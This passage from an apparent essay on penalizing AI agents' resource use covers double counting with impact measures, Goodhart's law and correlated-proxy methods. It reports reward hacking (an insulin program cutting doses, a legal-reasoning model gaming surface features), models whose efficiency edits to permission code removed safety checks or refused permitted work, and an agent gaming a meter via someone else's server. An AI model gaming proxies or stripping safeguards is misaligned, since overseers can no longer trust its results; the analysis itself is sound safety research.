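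$$0.75 \times 90 + 0.25 \times 103.50 \approx 93.38$$

dollars per unit. About $10 of what the buyer pays is therefore not a loss to society.

Excluding transfers from the penalty would exempt bribes. Paying an official $1,000 consumes nothing but could still change who gets a building permit.

### Unequal wealth and movable prices

A price reflects what people can afford as well as what they need. Suppose a poor town's hospital can pay $80 for a machine-hour to analyse scans, and a film studio would pay $120 to render an advertisement. An agent that could displace either would choose the hospital, because its loss appears smaller. Jenkins and colleagues count a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it, but allow analysts to give extra value to projects that meet poor people's basic needs. Doubling the hospital's figure to $160 would lead the agent to displace the studio instead. Market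 prices can't provide that weighting, and VCG has the same problem when participants bid with their own money.

An agent may also be able to change the price. In the data centre example, it might spread a rumour that the machines are unreliable. If everyone then values each hour at $50 less, the demand price becomes $150 - q$, and the price before the agent takes any hours falls from $100 to $50. The measured loss from taking 50 hours falls from $6,250 to $3,750, although the machines are as useful as before. VCG would have the same error, because people would honestly report their mistaken values.

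The designer could use prices from before the agent started. This prevents the rumour from lowering the penalty, but a fixed price of $100 is still 20% too low for a purchase of 50 hours. To account for both the rumour and the size of the purchase, the designer would need to know the whole demand curve in advance.

### Can taxes correct the prices?

The standard remedy for pollution is a Pigouvian tax, which charges the polluter for the harm that each extra unit causes. A tax of $0.05 raises the price of our kilowatt-hour to $0.20, so the agent's spending now reflects the damage to health. An ordinary sales tax can instead make spending a worse measure of harm, so the designer can't simply include or exclude all taxes.

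According to Ng and colleagues, a Pigouvian tax requires an authority that knows the cost of the harm fairly accurately and can make those who cause it pay. That cost may depend on which power station runs, which way the wind blows and who lives nearby. To set the tax, somebody has to predict the harm and decide how bad it is, which is much the same work as building an impact measure.

In a cap-and-trade system, an authority issues a fixed number of permits to pollute and lets trading set their price. Holders can use their permits or sell them. If trading costs nothing, the permits should end up with whoever gains most from using them. The authority still has to choose the total and check emissions, and carbon permits don't limit other harms, such as noise.

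Simulated agents respond to corrected incentives. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), an agent moving along a line can advance quickly and pollute heavily, advance slowly and pollute less, or take a costly detour that removes pollution. The agent ignored the cost of pollution when it learned only from its own rewards, but increasingly took the detour early on when it received a simple subsidy. *LOPT* (2023) trains a central planner to learn taxes and allowances for a group of agents. Both depend on a simulation that defines everyone's welfare, whereas a real tax authority has to estimate it.

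*Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises a different objection, that AI agents don't value money by default, so fines may not deter them. Giving them a financial interest could also set them against their users. A resource penalty avoids this because no money has to change hands. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (2026) similarly uses virtual payments when participants share a system for processing jobs. A participant that exceeds its debt limit must temporarily report that its jobs are worth nothing. Virtual accounts could also start with equal balances, which would remove the hospital's disadvantage against the film studio.

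### Agents that count other people's rewards

Some researchers leave out prices and put other people's prospects directly into the agent's objective. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give an agent its usual reward at every step, plus a bonus on the last step:

$$r_{\text{last}} = \alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s').$$

Here $r_1$ is the agent's own reward and $s'$ is the situation it leaves behind. Each $V$ is one guess about how well others could do from there, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects.

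They tested this in a gridworld where two agents each had to build a box in a locked factory, with only one key between them. In one experiment both agents acted at the same time, so the first received a share of the second's rewards throughout. The second followed fixed rules, and $\alpha_1$ was 1.

| Weight on the second agent ($\alpha_2$) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
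|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest values of the weight $\alpha_2$, the first agent left with the key and the second couldn't finish. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it once $\alpha_2$ exceeded 1/90. When $\alpha_2$ exceeded 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which moved 8 points from the first agent to the second.

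Returning the key takes extra effort, so a penalty on effort would make the agent less likely to return it. A penalty on spending wouldn't help either, because nobody in the gridworld sells keys.

But a considerate agent isn't always a low-impact one. In another example, the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. The agent walks around the garden if it gives the owner a weight of 1, but at a weight of 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path too. Alamdari and colleagues also propose a version that gives no credit for making people better off than they were at the start. When the agents share a doll, the original version moves it closer to most of them. The cautious version leaves it where it is, because moving it would make things worse for one of them.

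Their 2024 follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, describes a version that rewards the agent for keeping tasks available for others to start afterwards. A robot chef in a shared kitchen would then have a reason not to finish the milk. The milk might cost a dollar at the shop, but that price poorly reflects its value to a student who wants breakfast before the shop opens. This approach is close to AUP, except that it protects other people's abilities.

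*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses imagined values instead and penalizes an action only if it reduces them compared with doing nothing. Adding either kind of objective to a penalty on spending could penalize the agent twice for the same loss.

Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how to obtain realistic value functions, or how to compare people whose rewards have different scales. Their agent may also avoid finishing its task, because what it leaves behind counts toward its reward only when it finishes. They prove that this won't happen if every step has a negative reward and later rewards count as much as early ones. A small time penalty could therefore help, although it wouldn't measure harm.

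Tests with language models suggest that penalizing harm to others works only partly. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one team that harmed an absent team. Penalizing harmful favours reduced the rate of harm in the test cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the rate of favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic checks that reported downstream errors seemed to help agents find safer ways to do a favour instead of refusing.

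A penalty also lets a large enough task reward outweigh any fixed harm. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) instead makes acceptable treatment of the person affected a constraint on the agent's pursuit of other objectives. No reward can then justify serious harm, but the designer has to decide what counts as acceptable. If nobody were allowed to lose anything, the agent couldn't rent even one machine-hour, because somebody else would lose $100.50 worth of computing.

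## What goes wrong when resource and impact penalties are added together?

When an agent rents an hour of computer time, its spending rises and less computer time is left for others. A designer who penalizes both the spending and the effect on other people may count the same loss twice. This double counting can lead to more damage despite the larger penalty, because the extra penalty falls only on resource use and can push the agent towards a plan that uses less but damages more.

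Designers can easily miss the overlap between the two penalties. An impact measure already includes resource use if the state it compares with its baseline includes a battery level or a bank balance.

### How the overlap changes the agent's choice

Suppose an impact measure responds to the agent's resource use, $r$, and to everything else it changes, $h$. The impact penalty is $\lambda(\alpha r + h)$, where $\alpha$ is the impact the measure assigns to each unit of resources and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The designer then adds an ordinary resource penalty of $c$ per unit. The total is

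$$\lambda(\alpha r + h) + cr = (\lambda\alpha + c)\,r + \lambda h.$$

Adding $c$ raises the penalty per unit of resources from $\lambda\alpha$ to $\lambda\alpha + c$ but leaves the weight on other changes at $\lambda$. This can reverse the ranking of two equally rewarding plans, whereas raising $\lambda$ alone would increase both penalties in proportion and preserve the ranking.

An agent might have two plans that earn the same task reward. Plan A spends $100 and changes nothing else, while Plan B spends $10 and damages records that other people share.

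| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty for spending, at 0.02 per dollar | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Impact penalty for the damage | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total impact penalty | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Further resource penalty, at 0.02 per dollar | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Combined penalty | 4.0 | 2.9 |

With the impact penalty alone, the agent chooses plan A. With both penalties, it chooses plan B and damages the records to save $90.

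At 0.02 per dollar, the penalty for the damage equals the penalty for spending $125, so the agent will spend up to $125 more to avoid the damage. At 0.04 per dollar, it will spend only up to $62.50 more. Avoiding the damage takes an extra $90, so the agent avoids it at 0.02 but not at 0.04. Adding a further penalty of more than about 0.0078 per dollar to the original 0.02 is enough to make the agent stop avoiding the damage.

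The agent can also do nothing, which earns no reward and incurs no penalty. With the impact penalty alone, it carries out plan A whenever the task is worth more than 2. With both penalties, it carries out plan B when the task is worth more than 2.9 and otherwise does nothing, so it never chooses plan A, however large the task reward.

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 3 would make the combined penalties 8.0 and 8.3, and the agent would choose plan A again. But it would also refuse every task worth less than 8, including many it could do without damaging anything.

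### When both terms belong

Two penalties can both rise with resource use but count different harms. Suppose the impact measure counts the electricity that other people go without, but not the pollution from generating more power. A separate penalty for the pollution is justified because the measure omits that harm.

An operating cost can justify a further penalty too. The impact measure may cover what other people lose when the agent spends a dollar, while the designer has a tight budget and would want to save the dollar even if spending it hurt nobody. In that case 4.0 and 2.9 are the right totals, and plan B is better by the designer's own figures. If the designer finds that unacceptable, 2.5 was too small a penalty for the damage. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the addition is justified, so the designer has to know what each number stands for.

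People who appraise public projects face the same problem. In its slides *BUILD Grants Preparing a Benefit Cost Analysis* (2026), the US Department of Transportation tells grant applicants to avoid double-counting benefits. The Minnesota Department of Transportation gives a more specific rule for a spreadsheet that estimates how much a new cycling or walking route reduces emissions. Because the standard calculation already includes the effects of changes in driving mileage, analysts can use the spreadsheet's figure instead of a mileage-based estimate but can't add the two together.

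The value of an asset and the income from it overlap in the same way. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, describes an asset's market price as the most its owner could get by selling it, leasing it or using it differently. The price therefore already reflects the rent. Suppose some land brings in £3,500 a year forever and buyers discount future income at 3.5% a year. They would pay

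$$\frac{3{,}500}{0.035} = 100{,}000$$

pounds for it. An analyst who adds all the future rent to the price values the land at £200,000.

But rent and price can be added if they cover different years. Thirty years of rent is worth about £64,400 today, and the right to sell the land for £100,000 after that is worth about £35,600, for a total of £100,000. HM Treasury tells analysts to include the value an asset still has at the end of the period they are studying.

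The same reasoning applies to penalties on acquiring, holding and using money. If an agent earns a dollar and spends it, penalizing both acquisition and use counts that dollar twice. Penalizing the final balance and use avoids this. The final balance $m_T$ equals the starting balance $m_0$ plus acquisitions $A$ minus use $U$, so

$$c\,m_T + cU = c(m_0 + A).$$

Each dollar now counts once, whether the agent keeps or spends it. This combination also removes the incentive to burn surplus money, provided burning it counts as use.

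### Double counting inside AUP

Attainable utility preservation can give resources extra weight even without a separate resource penalty, because it adds up the changes for all the auxiliary goals and weights them equally. Suppose $n$ auxiliary goals depend on money and one depends on the shared records, and each has an attainable utility of 1 after the no-op. Plan A reduces each money goal by 0.1. Plan B reduces each money goal by only 0.01, but reduces the records goal by 0.5. Dividing by the total of $n+1$ gives these penalties:

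| Goals that depend on money | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
| 5 | 0.083 | 0.092 |
| 9 | 0.090 | 0.059 |

With nine money goals, the agent damages the records. The division doesn't help, because it divides both plans' penalties by the same number.

A penalty can count the same loss more than once even if its goals are chosen at random. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, using a few random goals was enough to protect the crate because the goals were correlated. The same correlation means that thirty goals may measure the loss of one resource thirty times.

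Whether spending should get this extra weight depends on what the goals represent. If nine in ten of the things people might want to do require money, spending affects more of them than damaged records would, and the extra weight is correct. If the designer happened to write down nine ways of buying things, the extra weight comes only from the list. Averaging similar goals before adding them up would fix the second case, but the designer would have to decide which goals are similar.

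Using a single auxiliary goal avoids repetition. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), AUP with one randomly generated goal let an agent complete its task while avoiding many side effects. But if that goal happens to depend heavily on energy, the whole penalty does too.

AUP already penalizes resource use, so adding an ordinary resource penalty counts the same use twice. In the battery example, a resource penalty set at the same rate as AUP's would double the total penalty for each unit used.

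With Turner's paperclip unit, this error could go unnoticed, because the penalty for making a paperclip comes mostly from the energy used. If the designer doubles the penalty on resource use before dividing by the budget, the unit roughly doubles too. Scaled penalties for resource use then barely change, while all other scaled penalties fall by about half. For example, with a budget of 50 units of 0.00002 each, an action that uses almost no energy but has a penalty of 0.0016 gets a scaled penalty of 1.6, which rules it out. After the doubling, its scaled penalty is about 0.8, so the agent might take it.

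Double counting can also happen over time. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, a lasting change differs from the baseline at every later step, and the agent incurs a penalty for it each time. A resource meter, however, records a dollar of spending only once. Adding the two penalties together therefore makes the weight on damage, relative to spending, depend on how many steps are left, which gives the agent a reason to do its damage late. The no-op baseline avoids this.

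### How the overlap affects the choice of penalty strength

A designer rarely knows every plan available to an agent, so the penalty weight can't be set by comparing plans one by one. Turner analysed this problem using an agent that maximizes

$$u(p) - \frac{I(p)}{N},$$

where $u(p)$ scores plan $p$ between 0 and 1, $I(p)$ is its impact, and a larger $N$ makes the penalty weaker. When $N$ is tiny, the agent does nothing. The designer raises $N$ slowly and hopes that a useful plan becomes the best one well before a catastrophic plan does. The agent switches from plan $p$ to a plan $q$ with a higher score and more impact when $N$ exceeds

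$$\frac{I(q) - I(p)}{u(q) - u(p)}.$$

Suppose a useful plan scores 0.3 and has an impact of 1, all from resource use. A catastrophic plan scores 1 and has an impact of 10, of which 1 comes from resource use and 9 from other harm. Doing nothing scores 0. Counting resource use more than once changes the values of $N$ at which each plan becomes the best:

| Times resource use is counted | Useful plan | Catastrophic plan |
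|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| 4 | Never | 13.0 |

With correct counting, once the useful plan appears, the designer can nearly quadruple $N$ before the agent causes a catastrophe. Double counting reduces that factor to less than two. When resource use counts four times, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe, the outcome Armstrong and Levinstein feared when they discussed lowering $\mu$ in small steps.

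Turner also derived a guarantee that doesn't require knowing every plan. If every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in score, then $N$ can at least triple (10 × 0.3 = 3) between the appearance of a satisfactory plan and the first catastrophe. Counting resources twice in the example lowers the impact ratio from 10 to 5.5, so the guaranteed factor falls to 1.65. Counting them four times lowers the factor below 1, so there is no longer any guarantee.

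This happens because the catastrophe in the example uses no more resources than the useful plan. If catastrophes always needed far more, counting resources twice could widen the gap between them. Extra weight on resources is therefore most dangerous where actions that use few resources have large effects, which is also where a resource penalty alone works worst.

Even if the gap is wide, the designer doesn't know where to start, because the first $N$ could already be too large. Turner suggests starting $N$ at the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by that amount each time.

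### Four ways to correct the overlap

A designer who knows $\alpha$ can subtract the overlap, $\lambda\alpha r$, from the combined penalty. In the example this removes 2.0 from plan A and 0.2 from plan B, so the agent chooses plan A again. But AUP doesn't specify $\alpha$, which depends on how much of the resource the agent already has. The designer might estimate it by computing AUP's penalty for an action that spends one dollar and does nothing else. Subtracting too much would be worse than leaving the overlap in. If the designer subtracts 0.05 per dollar from a combined rate of 0.04, the agent gains 0.01 for every dollar it wastes.

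Taking the larger of the two penalties doesn't require $\alpha$, only that both penalties use the same units. Plan A then gets 2.0 and plan B gets 2.7, as they should. But the smaller penalty no longer has any effect, even though the two may cover different harms. If the resource penalty is 0.05 per dollar, for example, it comes to 5.0 for plan A. If the agent also damages the records while carrying out plan A, its impact penalty rises from 2.0 to 4.5, but the larger penalty is still 5.0, so the agent isn't penalized for the damage.

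To recalibrate, a designer first chooses the total penalty rate for resources, then sets $c$ to the part of that rate the impact measure doesn't already include. If the right total is 0.02 per dollar, $c$ should be zero here. A designer who doesn't know $\alpha$ can instead adjust the weights until the agent makes good choices in tests. But each choice gives little information. If the agent prefers plan A to plan B, the designer learns only that its total rate is below about 0.028 per dollar. And if the harmful plans in the tests always use more resources too, the designer can't separate the weight on harm from the weight on resources. The agent could then pass every test and still choose a harmful plan that uses few resources once it is deployed.

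The remaining option is to turn one penalty into a constraint. The designer could set a spending limit and use only the impact penalty to rank the plans within it. The agent chooses plan A if the limit is $150, but a $50 limit rules out plan A and the agent chooses plan B. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how much a harmless plan might cost.

A designer could also limit impact and penalize spending, but Turner's comparison of limits and penalties gives a reason for caution. Suppose one plan scores 0.90 with an impact of 1 and another scores 0.91 with an impact of 5. An agent with an impact limit of 5 chooses the second plan, quintupling its impact for a gain of 0.01. An agent with an impact penalty chooses the second plan only when $N$ exceeds 400.

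A generous spending limit with a single impact penalty seems the best of these remedies. If the limit is too high, the agent may waste some money, but the limit doesn't change how much spending the agent will accept to avoid damage. A wrong value of $\alpha$, by contrast, distorts every comparison between a cheap plan and an expensive one.

### Counting twice on purpose

Keeping both penalties can help because either measure may be faulty. For example, a fuel meter detects when an agent takes a neighbour's fuel, a loss AUP can miss, while AUP detects a deleted database that hardly registers on a compute meter. If each measure misses 10% of harmful actions and their failures are independent, both miss only 1%. But some actions escape both, such as talking a retired teacher into a bad investment, and if both measures miss the same 10%, adding the second prevents no further harm.

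Adding the penalties is a poor way to get this protection, because a large resource penalty on plan A makes plan B look better by comparison. It would be safer to give each measure its own limit and have the agent reject any plan that exceeds either one. If plan A exceeds the resource limit and plan B exceeds the impact limit, the agent does neither and can look for another plan or ask for help.

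Two limits also block more harmless work. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, and each measure misses 10% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 20% of the harmless ones. One measure lets through 2 harmful actions and blocks 196 harmless ones. Two independent measures let through an average of 0.2 harmful actions and block about 353 harmless ones. HM Treasury recommends weighing the cost of preventing a risk against the damage and repairs that prevention avoids. By that rule, the second measure is worth having only if a harmful action is at least 87 times as bad as losing a harmless one. Deleting a company's records could plausibly be that bad, but sending a misspelled email probably isn't.

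A designer might still want to add the penalties if they don't know whether the impact measure detects spending. Suppose the measure is equally likely to penalize spending at 0.02 per dollar or not at all. The designer might compromise by adding 0.01 per dollar, which brings the average rate to 0.02, but the actual rate would be either 0.01 or 0.03. At 0.03, the penalties are 3.0 for plan A and 2.8 for plan B, so the agent chooses plan B and damages the records. Adding only 0.005 would keep plan A's penalty lower in both cases, but a designer who hadn't seen the two plans in advance couldn't know that.

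Counting damage twice is safer than counting spending twice. Suppose a second check on the shared records adds another 2.5 to plan B. The totals become 2.0 for plan A and 5.2 for plan B, and the agent will spend up to $250 to avoid damage that the designer valued at $125. This may waste money, but it leaves the records intact.

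## Does the proxy still work once an agent optimizes against it?

An agent with a resource penalty searches for plans that keep the penalty low, rather than picking one at random. Even if resource use and impact are correlated across almost all plans, the agent could still choose an exception that has a large impact but uses few resources, because the penalty for that plan is low.

### Twenty plans with the same reward

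Suppose an agent can choose among twenty plans that earn the same reward. Plan 1 uses 1 unit of resources, plan 2 uses 2, and so on up to plan 20. Plans 2 to 20 each have an impact equal to the resources they use, but plan 1 has an impact of 20. For example, plans 2 to 20 might fill the cauldron with buckets, while plan 1 opens a tap that floods the workshop.

Write $c_i$ for the cost of plan $i$, $I_i$ for its impact, and $\bar c$ and $\bar I$ for the averages. The correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship, is

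$$r = \frac{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)(I_i-\bar I)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (c_i-\bar c)^2\,\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)^2}} = \frac{484.5}{\sqrt{665 \times 646.95}} \approx 0.74.$$

Despite this seemingly decent evidence for the proxy, any penalty on resource use makes the agent choose plan 1, because the rewards are equal. Plan 1 ties with plan 20 for the greatest impact. Choosing a plan at random would give a lower average impact of 11.45. If plan 1 didn't exist, the same penalty would make the agent choose plan 2, which has an impact of 2.

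Adding more ordinary plans to the list raises the correlation without improving the choice:

| Number of plans | Correlation | Average impact | Impact of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.74 | 11.45 | 20 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 101.5 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 501.5 | 1,000 |

The correlation depends on all the plans, while the outcome depends only on the one the agent picks.

### Goodhart's law

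The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and all four can affect a resource penalty.

The mildest form of Goodhart's law is *regressional*, which needs only an imperfect correlation between the proxy and the target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose resource use and impact both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.74. A plan whose resource use is three standard deviations below average then has an expected impact about 2.2 standard deviations below average. The penalty still reduces impact, but by less than the drop in resource use suggests.

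The tap is an example of *extremal* failure. Among plans that use buckets, less energy means less water. An agent that keeps reducing its energy use will eventually find plans that don't use buckets, where this relationship need not hold. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

In *causal* failure, the proxy and the goal share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers are both longer and better, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, big construction jobs burn a lot of fuel and clear a lot of land, but a more efficient digger uses less fuel to clear the same amount. In *adversarial* failure, the agent manipulates the proxy, for instance by running its program on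 somebody else's server. According to the 2022 paper, its models were too weak to do this, and its results might not carry over to stronger ones.

How bad things get depends on how large the exceptions are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a very simple model,

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $M$ is the measure, $G$ the goal and $\xi$ the discrepancy. For a resource penalty, $M$ is minus the resource use and $G$ is minus the impact, so $\xi$ is the impact that the meter misses. If $\xi$ follows a bell curve, the law is very weak. If $\xi$ has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, meaning that enormous discrepancies are rare but not rare enough, then among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a *worse* result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a case in between, where the correlation among top scores shrinks to zero and further optimization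 is merely useless.

A resource meter fits this model only loosely, because resource use can't fall below zero and the impact the meter misses depends on the action. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a version of the model that doesn't assume independence. In practice, how well a resource penalty works depends on which actions use almost no resources, and opening a dam gate is one of them.

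### Searching harder finds the exceptions

Suppose one plan in a thousand is catastrophic and also uses fewer resources than any harmless plan. An agent that compares 10 randomly drawn plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%. The agent chooses such a plan whenever it finds one, because every harmless plan uses more resources. The correlation between resource use and impact across all possible plans is the same in all three cases, so a penalty that worked well on a weak agent could fail on a stronger one in the same environment.

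*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward causes catastrophe unless the designer specifies the proxy with an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. A price per kilowatt-hour contains very little of that information. The paper also proves that, under a mild condition, for any amount of information, some proxy leads to better results than today's if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. It calls this result Goldilocks' law.

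A limit on compute might therefore help in the same way as a penalty on search, by stopping the agent before it finds the exceptions. But the theorem only shows that a suitable proxy and limit exist, so a designer can't use it to decide whether the limit should be 10 plans or 10,000.

### Correlated proxies and a cheaper dose of insulin

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that designers choose proxies with some ordinary behaviour in mind, called the base policy. A reward function is an $r$-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ across the situations and actions that the base policy encounters. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

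If the base policy in the twenty-plan example chooses at random and the true reward is minus the impact, the resource penalty is a proxy with a correlation of 0.74. Choosing plan 1 is then reward hacking, because its impact of 20 is worse than the base policy's average of 11.45.

In one of their five test environments, the proxy is close to a penalty on spending. A program gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of the insulin. The two correlate under the base policy, but when the program optimized the proxy alone, its true reward was over eight times as bad as the base policy's.

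Their remedy subtracts a penalty for behaving differently from the base policy:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{base}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Here $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the average proxy reward of policy $\pi$, and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is how much the proxy varies under the base policy. The occupancy measure $\mu$ is how often each combination of situation and action occurs. The $\chi^2$ term grows quickly when the agent often does something that the base policy rarely does. The penalty needs to be stronger when the correlation is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves, as long as the agent only does things that the base policy sometimes does.

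| Insulin program | True reward (thousands; nearer zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a $\chi^2$ penalty on changes in actions only | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a $\chi^2$ penalty on changes in situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Penalizing changes in an insulin-dosing program's actions fails because the program can give slightly less insulin each time. Every dose looks normal, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A designer who checks an agent's savings one step at a time could make the same mistake.

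With the $\chi^2$ penalty, the best version beat the base policy in all five environments. But the researchers chose the penalty strength by looking at the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a designer can't do this when the true reward is unknown. To do it for a low-impact agent, the designer would need the impact measure that the meter was supposed to replace.

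### Better on average, worse at the extreme

When the formula is applied to the twenty plans, the agent spreads its choices over the twelve that use the fewest resources, and its average impact falls from 11.45 to about 7.5. But it chooses plan 1, which has the highest impact (20), about 16% of the time, while the random base policy chose a plan with that impact only 10% of the time.

If each unit of impact matters equally, 7.5 is the right figure and the agent has improved. But if an impact of 20 stands for a loss that no number of low-impact successes can make up for, such as the permanent deletion of a company's records, 7.5 is the wrong figure to use.

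Suppose the base policy never chose plan 1. The correlation would then be perfect, and the theorem's condition would also keep the agent from choosing plan 1, so the agent could safely choose plan 2. The protection comes from a base policy that already avoids harmful actions that use few resources, and a designer who has such a policy has already solved much of the problem.

Liu and colleagues train the agent to do as well as possible against the least favourable of all the reward functions that have the given correlation with the proxy, instead of training it on the proxy itself. Plan 1 is such a worst case, because no assignment of impacts with the same average, spread and correlation with cost gives it an impact above 20. With this objective, the agent still chooses plan 1 from the twenty plans about 14% of the time.

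Their method had better worst-case scores than Laidlaw's in their experiments. But when an agent did something the base policy never did, the worst case had no limit, so they left those runs out of the scores and separately reported how often this happened. That is understandable, but it means the scores would not cover an unfamiliar action that uses few resources and has a large effect.

A proxy with a lower correlation can be much safer if it catches the severe plans. For example, an alarm that flags only the two plans with an impact of 20 has a correlation with impact of just 0.50. An agent penalized for setting off the alarm picks at random from the other eighteen plans, so its average impact is 10.5, about half that of the agent with the meter, whose correlation is 0.74. If the designer forbids the flagged plans and also penalizes cost, the agent chooses plan 2.

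### When language models cut costs

Making a program more efficient can also remove a safeguard whose value doesn't show up in tests. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that handle permissions, for example to make them more efficient. A program might originally check permission before every protected action. A more efficient version stores the result and checks again only when the user's access token changes, and it passes every test.

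After the models had edited the programs for four rounds, the researchers introduced a rule under which permission could also depend on something outside the token. Under this rule, 22 of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe, while all the original programs still worked. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. So cutting resource use doesn't always remove something important, but the old tests didn't detect the cases where it had.

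In another part of the study, fully retesting each program before it ran preserved average savings of more than 43%, not counting the resources the checks used, and every final program was correct. The savings were compatible with safety because a program could fail a separate test no matter how much it saved. In a longer experiment, however, 6 of 48 programs that passed an updated set of tests still behaved unsafely on independent ones.

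Optimizing a proxy can also achieve nothing. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning by rewarding surface features of its answers. A designer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress, but in the second half of training the true reward averaged 0.03, while the proxy reward averaged 1.02.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method meant to stop an agent from learning such tricks. Before learning from a surprising new experience, the agent predicts how it would behave if it learned from the experience and if it didn't, then scores both futures using its current estimates of reward. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Across four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as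 agents trained on the true reward.

The agent first needs examples without the trick. In the robot tasks, random behaviour provided these because it rarely triggered the fault. In the gridworlds, the researchers removed the trick from the training environment by hand, which a designer can do only after noticing it.

### What happened in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) is the main test of AUP beyond tiny gridworlds. It uses the environment introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid where cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agents' tasks were to create grey cells in marked areas or to remove red ones. Fragile green patterns stood in the way, and the task reward did not depend on them.

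The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end with how they would have looked without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 to the score. The researchers trained AUP with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. They also tested a proxy that is much easier to compute, a penalty on the number of cells that differed from their starting state.

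| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Penalty on changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

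In the first three tasks, almost nothing changed unless the agent changed it, so the number of altered cells correlated strongly with damage to the green patterns. Penalizing that number protected the patterns better than AUP did in two of those tasks. In the fourth task, new yellow cells kept appearing on their own, so the same penalty rose whatever the agent did, and the agent wandered erratically. The correlation had depended on an environment that changed little without the agent.

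The penalty on changed cells wasn't a resource penalty, but the researchers also recorded how long the agents took. In the third task, AUP caused fewer side effects than the unpenalized agent but took about 780 steps, compared with 472. In the fourth, it again caused fewer side effects and took a third fewer steps. Measuring impact by time would have ranked the safer agent as worse in the third task and better in the fourth.

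Raising AUP's penalty weight from 0.1 to 5 in the easy task cut the side-effect score from 2.19 to zero, but it also cut the reward from 30.9 to zero because the agent stopped moving. Using eight auxiliary goals instead of one cut the reward to 0.2, which surprised the researchers. One reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, called it a proof of concept rather than a thorough evaluation of AUP and its competitors. Another noted that several results overlapped and asked what a given reduction in the score would mean in a more realistic setting.

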